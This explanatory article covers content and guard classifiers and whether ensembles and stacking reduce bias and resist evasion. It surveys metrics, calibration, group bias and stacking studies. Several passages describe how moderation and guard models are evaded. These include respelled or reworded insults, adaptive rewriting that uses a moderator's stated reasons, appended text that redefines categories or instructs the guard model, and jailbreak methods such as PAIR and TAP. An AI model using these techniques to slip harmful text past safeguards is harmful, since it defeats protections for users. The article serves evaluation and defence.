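# Combining Content Classifiers: Whether Ensembles and Stacking Reduce Bias and Resist Evasion

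## What is a content classifier, and how does a single one fail?

A content classifier is a model that scores text for harmfulness and flags it if the score passes a set threshold. Social platforms run classifiers on posts and comments. Chatbot companies run them on users' prompts and the chatbot's answers, where they are called guard models. Any single classifier tends to miss certain kinds of harm, some classifiers treat texts about one social group worse than texts about another, and a small change of wording can stop a text from being flagged.

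One common remedy is an ensemble, which uses a rule to combine the outputs of several classifiers into one decision. The rule may be a simple vote or, in stacking, a second model trained on the first models' scores. Other designs use a router to pick which specialist classifiers examine each text. Whether these designs help depends on how the individual classifiers fail and how researchers count the failures.

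### Scores and thresholds

OpenAI's free moderation service is a clear example of the steps. For each input, it returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories of harm. In the worked example from OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it only for violence. Text goes through the same steps.

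The threshold is the score above which a classifier flags a text. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. The filter removes both emails if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first if it is 0.95. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more spam through, and lowering it does the opposite. A classifier could avoid this trade-off only if it scored every harmful text above every harmless one.

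A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of harm only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the texts it scores at 0.9 are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) covered nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. The models were overconfident, and their calibration was poor on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety rules. OpenAI warns developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model. Poor calibration also affects ensembles, because an average of two scores is of little use if 0.9 from one classifier means the same as 0.6 from another.

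### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful (100) | Harmless (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 |

Now suppose the operator raises the threshold, so that the classifier flags 60 harmful texts and 9 harmless ones. The usual measures are as follows.

| Measure | Definition | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
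|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | flagged harmful texts ÷ all harmful texts | 80/100 = 80% | 60/100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | flagged harmless texts ÷ all harmless texts | 45/900 = 5% | 9/900 = 1% |
| Precision | flagged harmful texts ÷ all flagged texts | 80/125 = 64% | 60/69 = 87% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 71% | 71% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of harmless texts passed | 87.5% | 79.5% |

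F1 is the same in both columns, although one setting misses twice as many harmful texts and the other raises five times as many false alarms. An operator therefore cannot choose between the settings by F1 alone. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is an even worse guide. It is 93.5% at the lower threshold, but a classifier that flagged nothing would reach 90% on these texts. That classifier's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

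Precision also depends on how common harmful text is. If recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 5%, but only one text in a hundred is harmful, precision drops from 64% to about 14%. Most benchmarks contain a far larger share of harmful material than a real stream of posts does, so their precision figures overstate how well the classifier would do in practice. Google cautions that precision is of little use when a dataset has only one or two positive examples.

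### Two kinds of bias, and noise

"Bias" has two meanings in this field. Model bias is a model's tendency to err in the same direction on the same kind of text. A classifier that passes nearly every scam written in polite business prose has a model bias, regardless of who the victims are.

A classifier has group bias if its error rates differ between texts by or about different groups of people. For example, it might pass "my uncle is a Baptist" but flag "my uncle is a Muslim". OpenAI acknowledges in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) that its moderation model may have this bias towards some demographic attributes, because the bias is common in training data. To reduce it, OpenAI trained on sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filled with either a real group, which makes the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which makes it harmless.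 With 69,000 of these synthetic examples, an earlier version of the model improved from 0.417 to 0.551 on hateful content, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of precision and recall over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect). The increase shows that the model got better at detecting hateful content, but not how much the group bias fell.

Some of a classifier's errors are random, meaning they don't consistently lean one way. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained toxicity classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting point. The models were about equally accurate on average, yet the verdict could change with the seed for roughly 30% of the texts, including some on which the human annotators all agreed. The classifiers were small by present standards,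 so the 30% figure can't be assumed to hold for current ones. Still, a vote among retrained copies can average out random errors from training, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the copies share.

The categories overlap in practice. Gomez and colleagues found more of these arbitrary verdicts on texts about LGBTQ topics than on texts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. When noise affects texts about one group more often, it also harms that group as a whole, even if no single model is biased against it.

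### Altering a text without changing its meaning

People who want a harmful text such as "You are an idiot" to get past a classifier can respell or reword it. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) sort these changes by the size of the unit of text altered.

- At the level of characters, the writer adds, deletes or swaps letters: "You are an id1ot."
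- At the level of words, the writer substitutes an equivalent: "You are a dimwit."
- At the level of sentences, the writer adds, removes or paraphrases whole sentences: "Whoever taught you to think owes you a refund."

These levels match the units developers train their models on, which largely explains why one change can fool one classifier but not another. A filter that looks up whole words has no entry for "id1ot". A model that works on short runs of characters still finds most of the original pattern there, but it may not recognize "dimwit" unless its training data contained the word. Large language models split text into fragments of words, so an odd spelling produces unfamiliar fragments, and the effect of this depends on the model's training data. Whether a change succeeds also depends on the classifier's threshold. Lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.6 evades a threshold of 0.7 but not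 one of 0.5.

Recent language-model moderators differ from one another in the same way. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) covers four kinds of attack built from rebuttals in the style of a human annotator. The most damaging kind varied by model, but for a given model it was largely the same on both hate-speech datasets. A model's accuracy without an attack did not predict its robustness. The attacks also made harmless posts look hateful. On one dataset, the strongest attack reduced accuracy by a relative 69.7% on harmless texts and 23.1% on hateful ones.

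### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate is the share of malicious or altered texts that a classifier fails to flag, but studies use different denominators. Suppose someone rewrites all 100 harmful texts from the example above, of which the classifier caught 80, and it now misses 50, made up of the 20 it missed before and 30 it used to catch. A study that counts every malicious text would report 50%, while one that counts only the texts the classifier originally caught would report 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. Both measures are legitimate. An operator can use the first to see how much harmful text gets through, while the second isolates the effect of the rewriting.

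The number of attempts makes an even bigger difference. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined studies of chatbot jailbreaks and found that the definition of attack success varies between papers and within them, and that many papers leave it ambiguous. In one comparison they analyzed, one method had 392 tries per prompt and the other had one. An attack with a 1% chance on each try succeeds at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison was weak evidence of which method was better. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who can submit reworded posts to a classifier until one passes.

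A rewrite may also pass the classifier because it has lost its harmful meaning, in which case the classifier was right. To correct for this, *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which describes a moderation model, multiplies the share of rewrites that pass by a score for how much of the meaning survives. Other work counts a rewrite as a success only if its harmful intent is still recognisable above a set threshold. Percentages from the two methods are not comparable.

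### Guard models on Poly-Guard

The *POLY-GUARD* benchmark shows how uneven guard models are. To build it, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 official policies in eight domains, including social media, finance, law and code generation. They had language models write texts that break each rule, then had each text minimally edited into a harmless counterpart. They tested 19 guard models on the resulting set of more than 100,000 items, balanced between harmful and harmless.

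Performance varied widely with the kind of harm. On rules taken from Instagram, the average F1 over all 19 models was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. OpenAI's older text-only moderation service had a recall of zero in finance and in law. This is probably due in part to scope, since a filter for hate and violence isn't meant to detect a forged legal filing, but an operator who relied on it there would have had no protection. In social media, average precision was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479, so the models missed on average more than half of the harmful items.

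Newer versions of Meta's Llama Guard handled a broader range of content but did not improve on all of it. Average F1 on the Instagram rules rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, but the score on hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. Kang and colleagues also report that the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the eight-billion-parameter version, 0.485 to 0.423, and conclude that a larger model is not necessarily better. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because random guessing on a balanced test scores an F1 of about 0.5, and the small model stays close to that value in every domain. The larger model, which is more cautious and selective, scored lower than a model whose results are close to guesswork.

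For the attack test, Kang and colleagues appended text to harmful items to distract the guard model, redefine its categories or give it new instructions. They refined this text using feedback from the model. The table gives their results for the five strongest models, in percent.

| Guard model | F1, social media (messaging) | F1, finance | F1, law | F1, code | Attack success rate, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
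| WildGuard (Allen AI) | 76.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| LLM Guard (runs on GPT-4o) | 76.8 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 49.0 | 64.5 |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 73.3 | 75.4 | 52.1 | 63.5 | 67.7 |
| MDJudge 2 (OpenSafetyLab) | 73.7 | 76.9 | 65.6 | 56.5 | 77.6 |
| Granite Guardian 5B (IBM) | 69.5 | 85.0 | 66.8 | 64.0 | 92.8 |

Granite Guardian has the best F1 of the five on code but is the easiest to fool overall, which again suggests that accuracy on clean text and resistance to attack are separate properties.

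The attack success rates can understate how much harmful content a model misses, because the test includes only items that all five models flagged before the attack. This restriction makes the comparison between models fair, but it also excludes every item that any of them missed before the attack. In law, WildGuard's attack success rate was only 3.8%, but its recall on ordinary harmful items was 63.8%, so it missed more than a third of them without any attack.

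### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

In a fixed test, researchers prepare the altered texts in advance, without access to the defence being tested. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets a particular defence and revises the text based on how it responds. An attacker who has the model's internal parameters has white-box access. One who sees only inputs and outputs has black-box access, but can still adapt by trying again.

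Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat, but their results can become less reliable over time. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% of the newly written ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the training data, in which case a high score on a well-known fixed test may partly reflect memorization.

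In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive testing on the same 5,002 harmful posts from Chinese platforms, which moderation had missed and users later reported. Seven leading language models, acting as moderators, missed an average of 38.4% of the unchanged posts. An automated attacker then rewrote the posts over twelve rounds, using each moderator's verdicts and stated reasons to improve its strategy. The average miss rate rose to 80.3% of all the harmful posts, counting a rewrite only if its harmful meaning stayed recognisable. Even the most resistant models let through about 73%. Fine-tuning three smaller models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform improved one by about three points and made the other two slightly worse.

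The 80.3% figure depends on the experiment's setup. The attacker saw the moderator's reasons, which an ordinary user rarely does, and its success depended heavily on which language model did the rewriting. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was 73.0% with the rewriting model used in the main experiment, 39.9% with a weaker one, and 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which mostly refused the work or returned harmless versions. Jian and colleagues also did not measure false positives, so a moderator that flagged everything would have looked perfect.

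When the same researchers took rewrites tuned against one moderator and submitted them to another, the rewrites kept 66–73% of their original success rate. This matters for ensembles because it shows that the models' blind spots overlap heavily but not completely. The researchers did not tune any rewrite against two models at once.

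## How does stacking combine several classifiers?

Different classifiers miss partly different texts, so a second classifier can catch some of what the first one misses. Whether the ensemble flags those texts depends on its combination rule. Under a majority vote, a text flagged by only one of three members passes, even when that member is right. Stacking replaces the fixed rule with a meta-learner, a model that learns from labelled texts how much weight to give each member's score.

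### Voting, averaging, bagging and boosting

In a majority vote, the ensemble flags a text if more than half of its members flag it. An ensemble with an even number of members also needs a rule for ties. Averaging uses the members' scores instead of their yes-or-no decisions, and the ensemble flags a text if the mean score passes the threshold. One score far from the threshold can therefore outweigh two that are slightly on the other side. Some designs use the highest score, so the ensemble flags a text if any member flags it.

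The choice among these rules may matter little if the classifiers are alike. Mnassri, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2022), in *BERT-based Ensemble Approaches for Hate Speech Detection*, combined three classifiers that all used BERT, an early Google language model. On a set of ordinary tweets, the best single classifier had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged across classes) of 75.5%. Voting, averaging and taking the highest score all reached about 75.9%. The paper also reports an F1 of 97% and an accuracy of 77.6% for stacking in the same experiment, but that result is unusable because no single set of predictions can produce both numbers.

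Bagging and boosting are methods for training the classifiers as well as combining them. In bagging, the developer draws many random samples from the training data, with replacement, trains one model on each sample and combines their predictions by voting. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the examples, so the models differ somewhat. Bagging helps only with learning methods that are sensitive to small changes in the data, such as decision trees and neural networks.

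Boosting trains models one after another. Each new model gives extra weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and the final classification is a weighted vote of all the models.

Both methods usually start from a single learning algorithm. Sesmero, Ledezma and Sanchis (2015) note in *Generating ensembles of heterogeneous classifiers using Stacked Generalization* that stacking has become a common way to combine models of different kinds.

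### The stacking procedure

Wolpert (1992) introduced the method in *Stacked Generalization*, in a version that holds out one training example at a time. The version now in common use, which Ting and Witten (1999) describe in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, holds out larger portions called folds. With 1,000 labelled texts and three members, the fold version might go as follows.

1. Split the texts at random into five folds of 200.
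2. Train each member on four of the folds and use it to score the texts in the fifth.
3. Repeat with a different fold held out each time, until every text has three scores from models that did not train on it.
4. Train the meta-learner on these 1,000 rows of scores, with the human labels as the right answers.
5. Retrain each member on all 1,000 texts.

The retrained members each score a new text, and the meta-learner combines the three scores into one. Training takes 19 runs: 15 for the held-out scores, three for the final members and one for the meta-learner. In general, *g* members and *J* folds require *g*(*J* + 1) + 1 runs. Holding out one text at a time would take 3,004 runs here, so developers prefer folds.

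Scores on the members' own training texts would mislead the meta-learner, although collecting them would take much less computation because each member would be trained only once. For example, a member might give each text the label of the most similar text in its training data. For a text it trained on, the most similar text is that text itself, so the member is always right. It might be right only 60% of the time on new texts, but the meta-learner would give it nearly all the weight because of its perfect record on the training texts. If every member had memorised its training data, they would all agree on every training text, and the meta-learner would have no disagreements to learn from.

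Developers who stack ready-made guard models can skip the folds and train only the meta-learner, using labelled texts that the guard models have never seen. That condition is hard to verify. Young suspected that public benchmark prompts had leaked into guard models' training data. If so, a meta-learner trained on those prompts would give too much weight to the models that had memorised them.

Wolpert showed that some familiar methods are special cases of stacking. Plain averaging is a stack whose meta-learner gives every member the same weight, regardless of the training data. If the meta-learner instead gives all the weight to the member that does best on held-out data, stacking amounts to picking the single best model. Wolpert called both meta-learners "extraordinarily dumb" and expected better ones to improve the results.

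In one of Wolpert's experiments, the task was to predict how a letter is pronounced from a window of seven letters. Each of the three members saw only one letter: the middle one, the one before it or the one after it. The member that saw the middle letter was right 69% of the time, and the other two were right 23% and 25% of the time. The stack was right 88% of the time. The gain was large because of the unusual design, which gave each member information that the others lacked. Moderation models that all read the whole text have much less to add to one another. *XStacking* (2025), which proposes a more explainable form of stacking, also says that a meta-learner can gain little from members whose predictions are highly correlated.

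### A worked example

Suppose an ensemble has three members. One works on whole words, one on short runs of characters and one on the meaning of whole sentences. The meta-learner is a logistic regression, which multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts the total *z* into a number between 0 and 1:

*z* = −3 + 1 × word score + 4 × character score + 2 × sentence score

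final score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

In this example, the character-based model has the largest weight because it was best at detecting misspelled abuse, which was common in the training texts. The members and the ensemble all use a threshold of 0.5.

| Text | Word | Character | Sentence | Majority vote | Average | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an id1ot" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | passed (1 of 3) | 0.45, passed | 0.80, flagged |
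| "You are a dimwit" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | flagged (2 of 3) | 0.53, flagged | 0.40, passed |

For "id1ot", the total is −3 + 0.1 + 3.6 + 0.7 = 1.4, which gives a final score of 0.80. The stack catches an insult that both simpler rules miss because the meta-learner has learned that the character-based model usually classifies this kind of text correctly.

For "dimwit", the total is −3 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 1.4 = −0.4, which gives 0.40. The character-based model misses the insult, perhaps because "dimwit" never appeared in its training data. The other two models detect it, but their weights are too small to make up for the low character score. With that score at 0.10, both would need scores of about 0.87 for the stack to flag the text.

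The large weight can also cause false alarms, because any character score above 0.75 is enough to flag a text, even if the other two members score it at zero. The stack therefore behaves much like its character-based member, with some correction from the others. Learned weights help while the heavily weighted member is reliable, but when that member misclassifies a text, the stack can do worse than a plain average.

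Adding altered texts to the meta-learner's training data would change the weights, but would mainly help with the kinds of alteration included. A more flexible meta-learner could learn a rule such as "flag if the character score is high, or if both of the others are". This rule would catch both insults in the table, but a flexible meta-learner needs more data and can fail in other ways.

### Which meta-learner, and what to feed it

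Wolpert warned that a poor meta-learner can make the stack less accurate than its members. In his example, a member is right 70% of the time, whatever its answer, so the best policy is always to accept its answer. But a meta-learner that looks at only a handful of past cases may, by chance, see mostly wrong answers and learn to reject the member's answers. This happens about 22% of the time with three past cases and less than 1% of the time with thirty. Wolpert therefore recommended smooth, simple meta-learners that draw on many examples at once.

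Ting and Witten tested this advice on ten datasets, none of which involved moderation. The members were a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier (which treats each feature as independent evidence) and a nearest-neighbour model. They tried four meta-learners and gave each one either the members' probabilities or only their final labels.

The best combination was a linear regression trained on probabilities. It had a lower error rate than the single member that did best on held-out data on nine of the ten datasets, and tied on the tenth. With this meta-learner, probabilities gave fewer errors than labels on seven datasets and more on one. Unlike labels, probabilities show how close a member came to flagging a text. Members that score a text at 0.49 and 0.01 both pass it, but only the first was close to flagging it. The advantage of probabilities depended on the meta-learner. When Ting and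 Witten used a decision tree to combine the members, labels worked better on eight of the ten datasets.

They also compared stacking with a majority vote. The table gives error rates in percent for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Best single member | Majority vote | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 17.1 | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| Credit | 17.4 | 16.1 | 16.2 |
| Euthyroid | 1.9 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Vowel | 2.6 | 13.0 | 2.5 |

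On the horse and credit data, voting did as well as stacking with far less work. It did badly on the other two datasets because some classifiers were much weaker than the best one. On the vowel data, naive Bayes was wrong 51% of the time and the decision tree 23%, so they often outvoted a nearest-neighbour model that was wrong less than 3% of the time. The meta-learner instead gave nearly all the weight to the nearest-neighbour model. An operator has less reason to stack classifiers that are about equally accurate than classifiers whose accuracy varies widely.

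Stacking also needs enough labelled data. It clearly beat the best single member only on the four largest datasets, which had about 3,000 to 20,000 examples. On two other datasets, of 214 and 351 examples, it made more errors than bagging or boosting had in earlier experiments. Ting and Witten attribute this to held-out scores being unreliable when data are scarce.

Another advantage of simple meta-learners is that people can read their weights. In *Stacked Regressions*, Breiman (1996) allowed no negative weights when stacking models that predict quantities. Ting and Witten found that this restriction made almost no difference to accuracy in classification, but kept it because the weights were easier to interpret. The weights still explain only part of a decision, since they might show that the character-based model determined the result, but not what in the text led to its score. *XStacking*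 describes this as one black box nested inside another, which is a problem for a platform that has to tell users why it removed their posts.

Logistic meta-learners are still in use. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which detects false statements made by language models, uses one to combine tree-based models, a neural network and other classifiers. It converts each score *p* to log-odds, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), before weighting it. On this scale the step from 0.90 to 0.99 is slightly larger than the step from 0.50 to 0.90, so a nearly certain classifier has much more influence than a fairly confident one. This is useful when the certainty is justified, but it does harm if the classifier is overconfident and the meta-learner has not learned to discount it.

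### Early stacked detectors of hate speech

Burnap and Williams built the first ensemble for detecting hate speech, according to *Selecting and combining complementary feature representations and classifiers for hate speech detection* (Cruz, de Sousa and Cavalcanti, 2022). Their ensemble took a majority vote of three classifiers on 1,901 tweets posted after the murder of the British soldier Lee Rigby, about 12% of which were hateful.

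Malmasi and Zampieri named ensembles and meta-learning as their next step in *Detecting Hate Speech in Social Media* (2017), and used stacking in *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (2018). Montani and Schuller used a logistic meta-learner to combine classifiers of German tweets. Paschalides and colleagues built a three-layer stack of neural networks that used words, characters and information about the post. The researchers tested all of these systems only on ordinary labelled posts, not on text altered to evade detection.

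Cruz and colleagues paired eight learning algorithms with five ways of turning text into numbers and tested the resulting classifiers on four ordinary hate-speech datasets. Combining all the classifiers gave worse results than combining a subset chosen because its members rarely misclassified the same texts.

*amsqr at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Mosquera, 2020) describes an early system that took evasion into account. The system was entered in a competition to detect offensive tweets, part of the SemEval series of language-processing contests. Mosquera noticed in the training data that some users had deliberately disguised insults to get past filters, and the entry used two defences against this.

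The first was text normalisation, which undoes disguises before the text reaches a classifier. A dictionary and spelling rules replaced slang and respellings with standard words, so "dumba$$es" became "dumb asses". A lookup table replaced unusual characters with the ordinary letters they resemble.

The other defence was a stack of 42 members. They included BERT models, other neural networks, classifiers based on runs of characters, and a count of question marks. Several members had two versions, one for the original text and one for the normalised text, so the meta-learner could use both. Mosquera reasoned that an attacker could guess which popular model a filter was built on and prepare texts to fool it, but would find it harder to fool many different models trained on different data.

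Mosquera did not test that reasoning and leaves experiments with attacks to future work. The entry's scores come from the ordinary competition tweets. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for the stack and three of its members on the 2020 and 2019 tests.

| Model | 2019 test | 2020 test |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | 82.6 | 91.3 |
| BERT, original text | 76.3 | 91.4 |
| BERT, normalised text | 76.7 | 91.3 |
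| Convolutional neural network | 80.0 | 90.7 |

The stack came tenth of 82 entries in 2020, although one of its members scored very slightly higher. That member was much weaker on the 2019 tweets, where the stack beat every member listed by at least 2.5 points. The benefit of stacking here was consistency, since nobody could have known in advance which member would do best on each test. Normalisation made little difference to the BERT model in either year, but this is weak evidence of how well normalisation works against deliberate disguises, which may have been rare in the test tweets.

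The competition also exposed a weakness of learned weights, their dependence on the labels used to train them. Annotators had marked 79% of tweets containing "sick", "disgusting" or "sucks" as offensive in the main training set, compared with 55% in the 2020 test. Both the members and the meta-learner had learned from the stricter labels, which led to false alarms.

### Stacking language models

Two studies from 2026 apply stacking to large language models. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) compares a meta-learner with voting and averaging, though for labelling training data and not for live moderation. Four open models scored about 240,000 web texts in German, English and Vietnamese. Their scores differed greatly. Gemma 2 gave 6.0% of the texts more than a 50% chance of being hateful, while Llama 3.1 did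 so for only 0.2%. Because the models are calibrated so differently, weighting them equally is a poor way to combine them.

The researchers turned the four models' judgments into labels in three ways. In the vote, a text was labeled hateful if at least two models judged it hateful. Averaging compared the mean probabilities of the two classes. The meta-learner was a set of decision trees trained on seven datasets with human labels. To compare the three sets of labels, the researchers trained a small Llama 3.2 model and Qwen2.5-14B, one of the four models that had judged the texts, on each set and tested them on sixteen hate-speech datasets. The table gives macro-F1 in percent.

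| Model trained on the labels | Human labels only | Vote | Average | Meta-learner | Human labels and meta-learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 54.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 63.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 76.1 | 72.8 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 76.7 |

For the small model, the meta-learner's labels were better by more than six points. For the large one, plain averaging was slightly better, which contradicts the paper's summary that the meta-learner was consistently better. The comparison also favours the meta-learner, because it was trained on human labels that the other two rules did not use, and the test data included texts from the same seven datasets. But the pattern was the same on the nine remaining datasets, where the meta-learner led by about nine points for the small model and trailed averaging by 1.5 points for the large one. None of the test texts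 had been altered to fool these models.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, stacked classifiers designed for moderation. Their classifier, SIREN, runs a text through an ordinary language model and feeds the activity of selected neurons from all its layers into a small neural network, which judges whether the text is harmful. They built one SIREN classifier on each of four language models, two from the Qwen3 family and two from the Llama 3 family. They then trained another small neural network as a meta-learner on a held-out set of texts, and tried every combination of two, three and four classifiers.

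The best stack reached an average F1 of 87.7% over seven benchmarks, compared with 86.7% for the best single classifier. This one-point gain is probably slightly overstated, because it is the highest of eleven results on the same benchmarks. Seven of the eleven stacks scored below the best single classifier. The table, which rearranges the results, shows that one member accounts for most of the low scores. The classifier built on the 8-billion-parameter (8B) Llama model scored 86.3% on its own.

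| Members | Average F1 | With Llama 8B added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen 4B | 86.7 | 85.2 |
| Llama 1B | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Qwen 0.6B, Qwen 4B | 87.0 | 86.3 |
| Qwen 0.6B, Llama 1B | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| Qwen 4B, Llama 1B | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| Qwen 0.6B, Qwen 4B, Llama 1B | 87.7 | 87.4 |

Adding the Llama 8B classifier lowered the score in six of seven cases, although it was the second-best classifier on its own. Stacking it with only Qwen 4B did worse than using either classifier alone, the kind of failure Wolpert warned about. A classifier's own accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of how much it helped the stack.

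Jiao and colleagues' results only weakly support their suggestion that mixing model families helps because different architectures pick up complementary signs of harm. The best pair and the best trio both mix families, but every trio must, since each family has only two models. The four mixed pairs average 86.05%, compared with 86.4% for the two same-family pairs. Without the pairs that include Llama 8B, the mixed pairs still average slightly less, at 86.9% compared with 87.0% for the remaining same-family pair.

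The meta-learner needs almost no computation, but every member has to process every text, so the increase from stacking depends on the members' sizes. Jiao and colleagues say that stacking doubles the computation of a single SIREN classifier. But the language models in the best stack have about 5.6 billion parameters in total, compared with 4 billion for the best single classifier, which suggests an increase of roughly 40%. Using all four models would take more than three times as much computation as the best single classifier and score lower than the best trio. SIREN starts from a low base, though. The researchers estimate that a conventional guard model, which writes out its verdict, needs about four times as much computation as a SIREN classifier on the same language model.

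The benchmarks include some jailbreak prompts, but the stacks' results are averages over all seven benchmarks, and the researchers did not alter any texts to evade the stack. The one-point gain is therefore evidence about ordinary accuracy, not about resistance to evasion.

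## How do ensembles of specialist models and written rules work?

A stack learns from labelled texts how to combine its members' scores. Developers can also write the combination rule by hand, give more weight to members that have recently been right, or send each text to the members that suit it best. Researchers call all of these designs ensembles of "experts". In an ensemble of specialists, the experts are trained models, each built for one kind of harm, attack or dialect. The word also appears in "expert system", which means a set of rules that people write, such as "a text that gives instructions for self-harm is unsafe".

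### Logical rules over category scores

Many moderation models score each category of harm separately, and the scores can contradict one another. A text might score 0.7 for self-harm instructions and 0.3 for self-harm, even though all self-harm instructions count as self-harm. The guard model R²-Guard (Kang and Li, 2025) uses 52 written rules to deal with such contradictions. Of these, 35 are direct rules, which link a category to the final verdict ("self-harm implies unsafe"), and 17 are indirect rules, which link categories to each other ("self-harm instructions imply self-harm").

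R²-Guard processes a text in five steps.

1. Existing classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, score the text for each category and for being unsafe overall.
2. R²-Guard lists every possible combination of yes-or-no answers to these questions. Each combination is called a possible world.
3. It multiplies the scores together to get the likelihood of each world. A score of 0.4 for self-harm contributes 0.4 to worlds where the answer is yes and 0.6 to worlds where it is no.
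4. For every rule that a world obeys, it multiplies that world's likelihood by e^*w*, where *w* is the weight of the rule.
5. It adds up the results for the worlds in which the text is unsafe and divides by the total for all worlds. This gives the final score.

Suppose self-harm is the only category, with a score of 0.40, and the overall unsafe score is 0.48. The rule "self-harm implies unsafe" has a weight of 5, so obeying it multiplies a world's likelihood by about 148.

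| Self-harm | Unsafe | Likelihood from the scores | Obeys the rule | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.60 × 0.52 = 0.312 | Yes | 46.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.60 × 0.48 = 0.288 | Yes | 42.7 |
| Yes | No | 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.208 | No | 0.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.192 | Yes | 28.5 |

The final score is (42.7 + 28.5) ÷ 117.7, or about 0.60, so a text that would have passed at a threshold of 0.5 is now flagged. The score rises because the rule gives almost no weight to the world in which the text is about self-harm and yet safe. Kang and Li give a similar example, a passage that touches on both sex and self-harm. The rules raise its overall score from 0.48 to 0.63, even though all its category scores are below 0.5.

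Direct rules penalise only worlds in which the text is safe, so they can raise the overall score but never lower it. This helps with texts that look mildly suspicious in several ways at once, but it also raises the scores of harmless texts. With direct rules of weight 5, a text that scores 0.2 overall and 0.05 in each of twenty categories ends up with an overall score of about 0.41. A threshold that suited the original classifiers may therefore be too low for R²-Guard.

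The number of possible worlds doubles with every added category, so twenty categories and a verdict produce about two million. Kang and Li therefore built a second version, which sorts related categories into clusters and works through one cluster at a time. Splitting twenty categories into four clusters of five reduces the total to 256 worlds. The second version was about as accurate as the first, and its reasoning step took 6% as long.

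The weights can be learned from simulated data, without human labels. Kang and Li drew random category scores, discarded combinations that broke an indirect rule, and labelled the rest unsafe if any category scored above 0.5. They then chose the weights that best reproduced these labels. The weights' values seem to matter little as long as they are large. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.927 with learned weights and 0.931 with every weight set to 10.

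### What the rules add

Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with a simple ensemble that used the same classifiers and took the highest category score. Across six datasets, the simple ensemble's area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.833. Direct rules raised the average to 0.841, and direct and indirect rules together raised it to 0.882, so most of the benefit came from combining the two kinds of rule.

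The gain was largest on TwinSafety, a dataset that Kang and Li built from pairs of similar safe and unsafe texts, where the score rose from 0.642 to 0.780. The average gain on the other five datasets was about three points. But one classifier in the ensemble, NVIDIA's Aegis-Permissive, scored 0.773 on TwinSafety by itself. Taking the highest of the classifiers' scores had made the ensemble much worse than its best member, and most of the gain from the rules came from recovering that loss. Kang and Li did not try a trained meta-learner on the same scores, so their results don't show whether written rules work better than stacking.

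They also tested R²-Guard on jailbreaks, using AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of all prompts in the set that scored 0.5 or less.

| Attack | Highest category score | R²-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| Suffix tuned against a small imitation of R²-Guard | 34.4 | 2.7 |
| AutoDAN, which evolves prompts from a starting pool | 19.8 | 5.5 |
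| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt | 44.3 | 41.7 |
| TAP, which explores many such rewrites | 72.2 | 63.1 |

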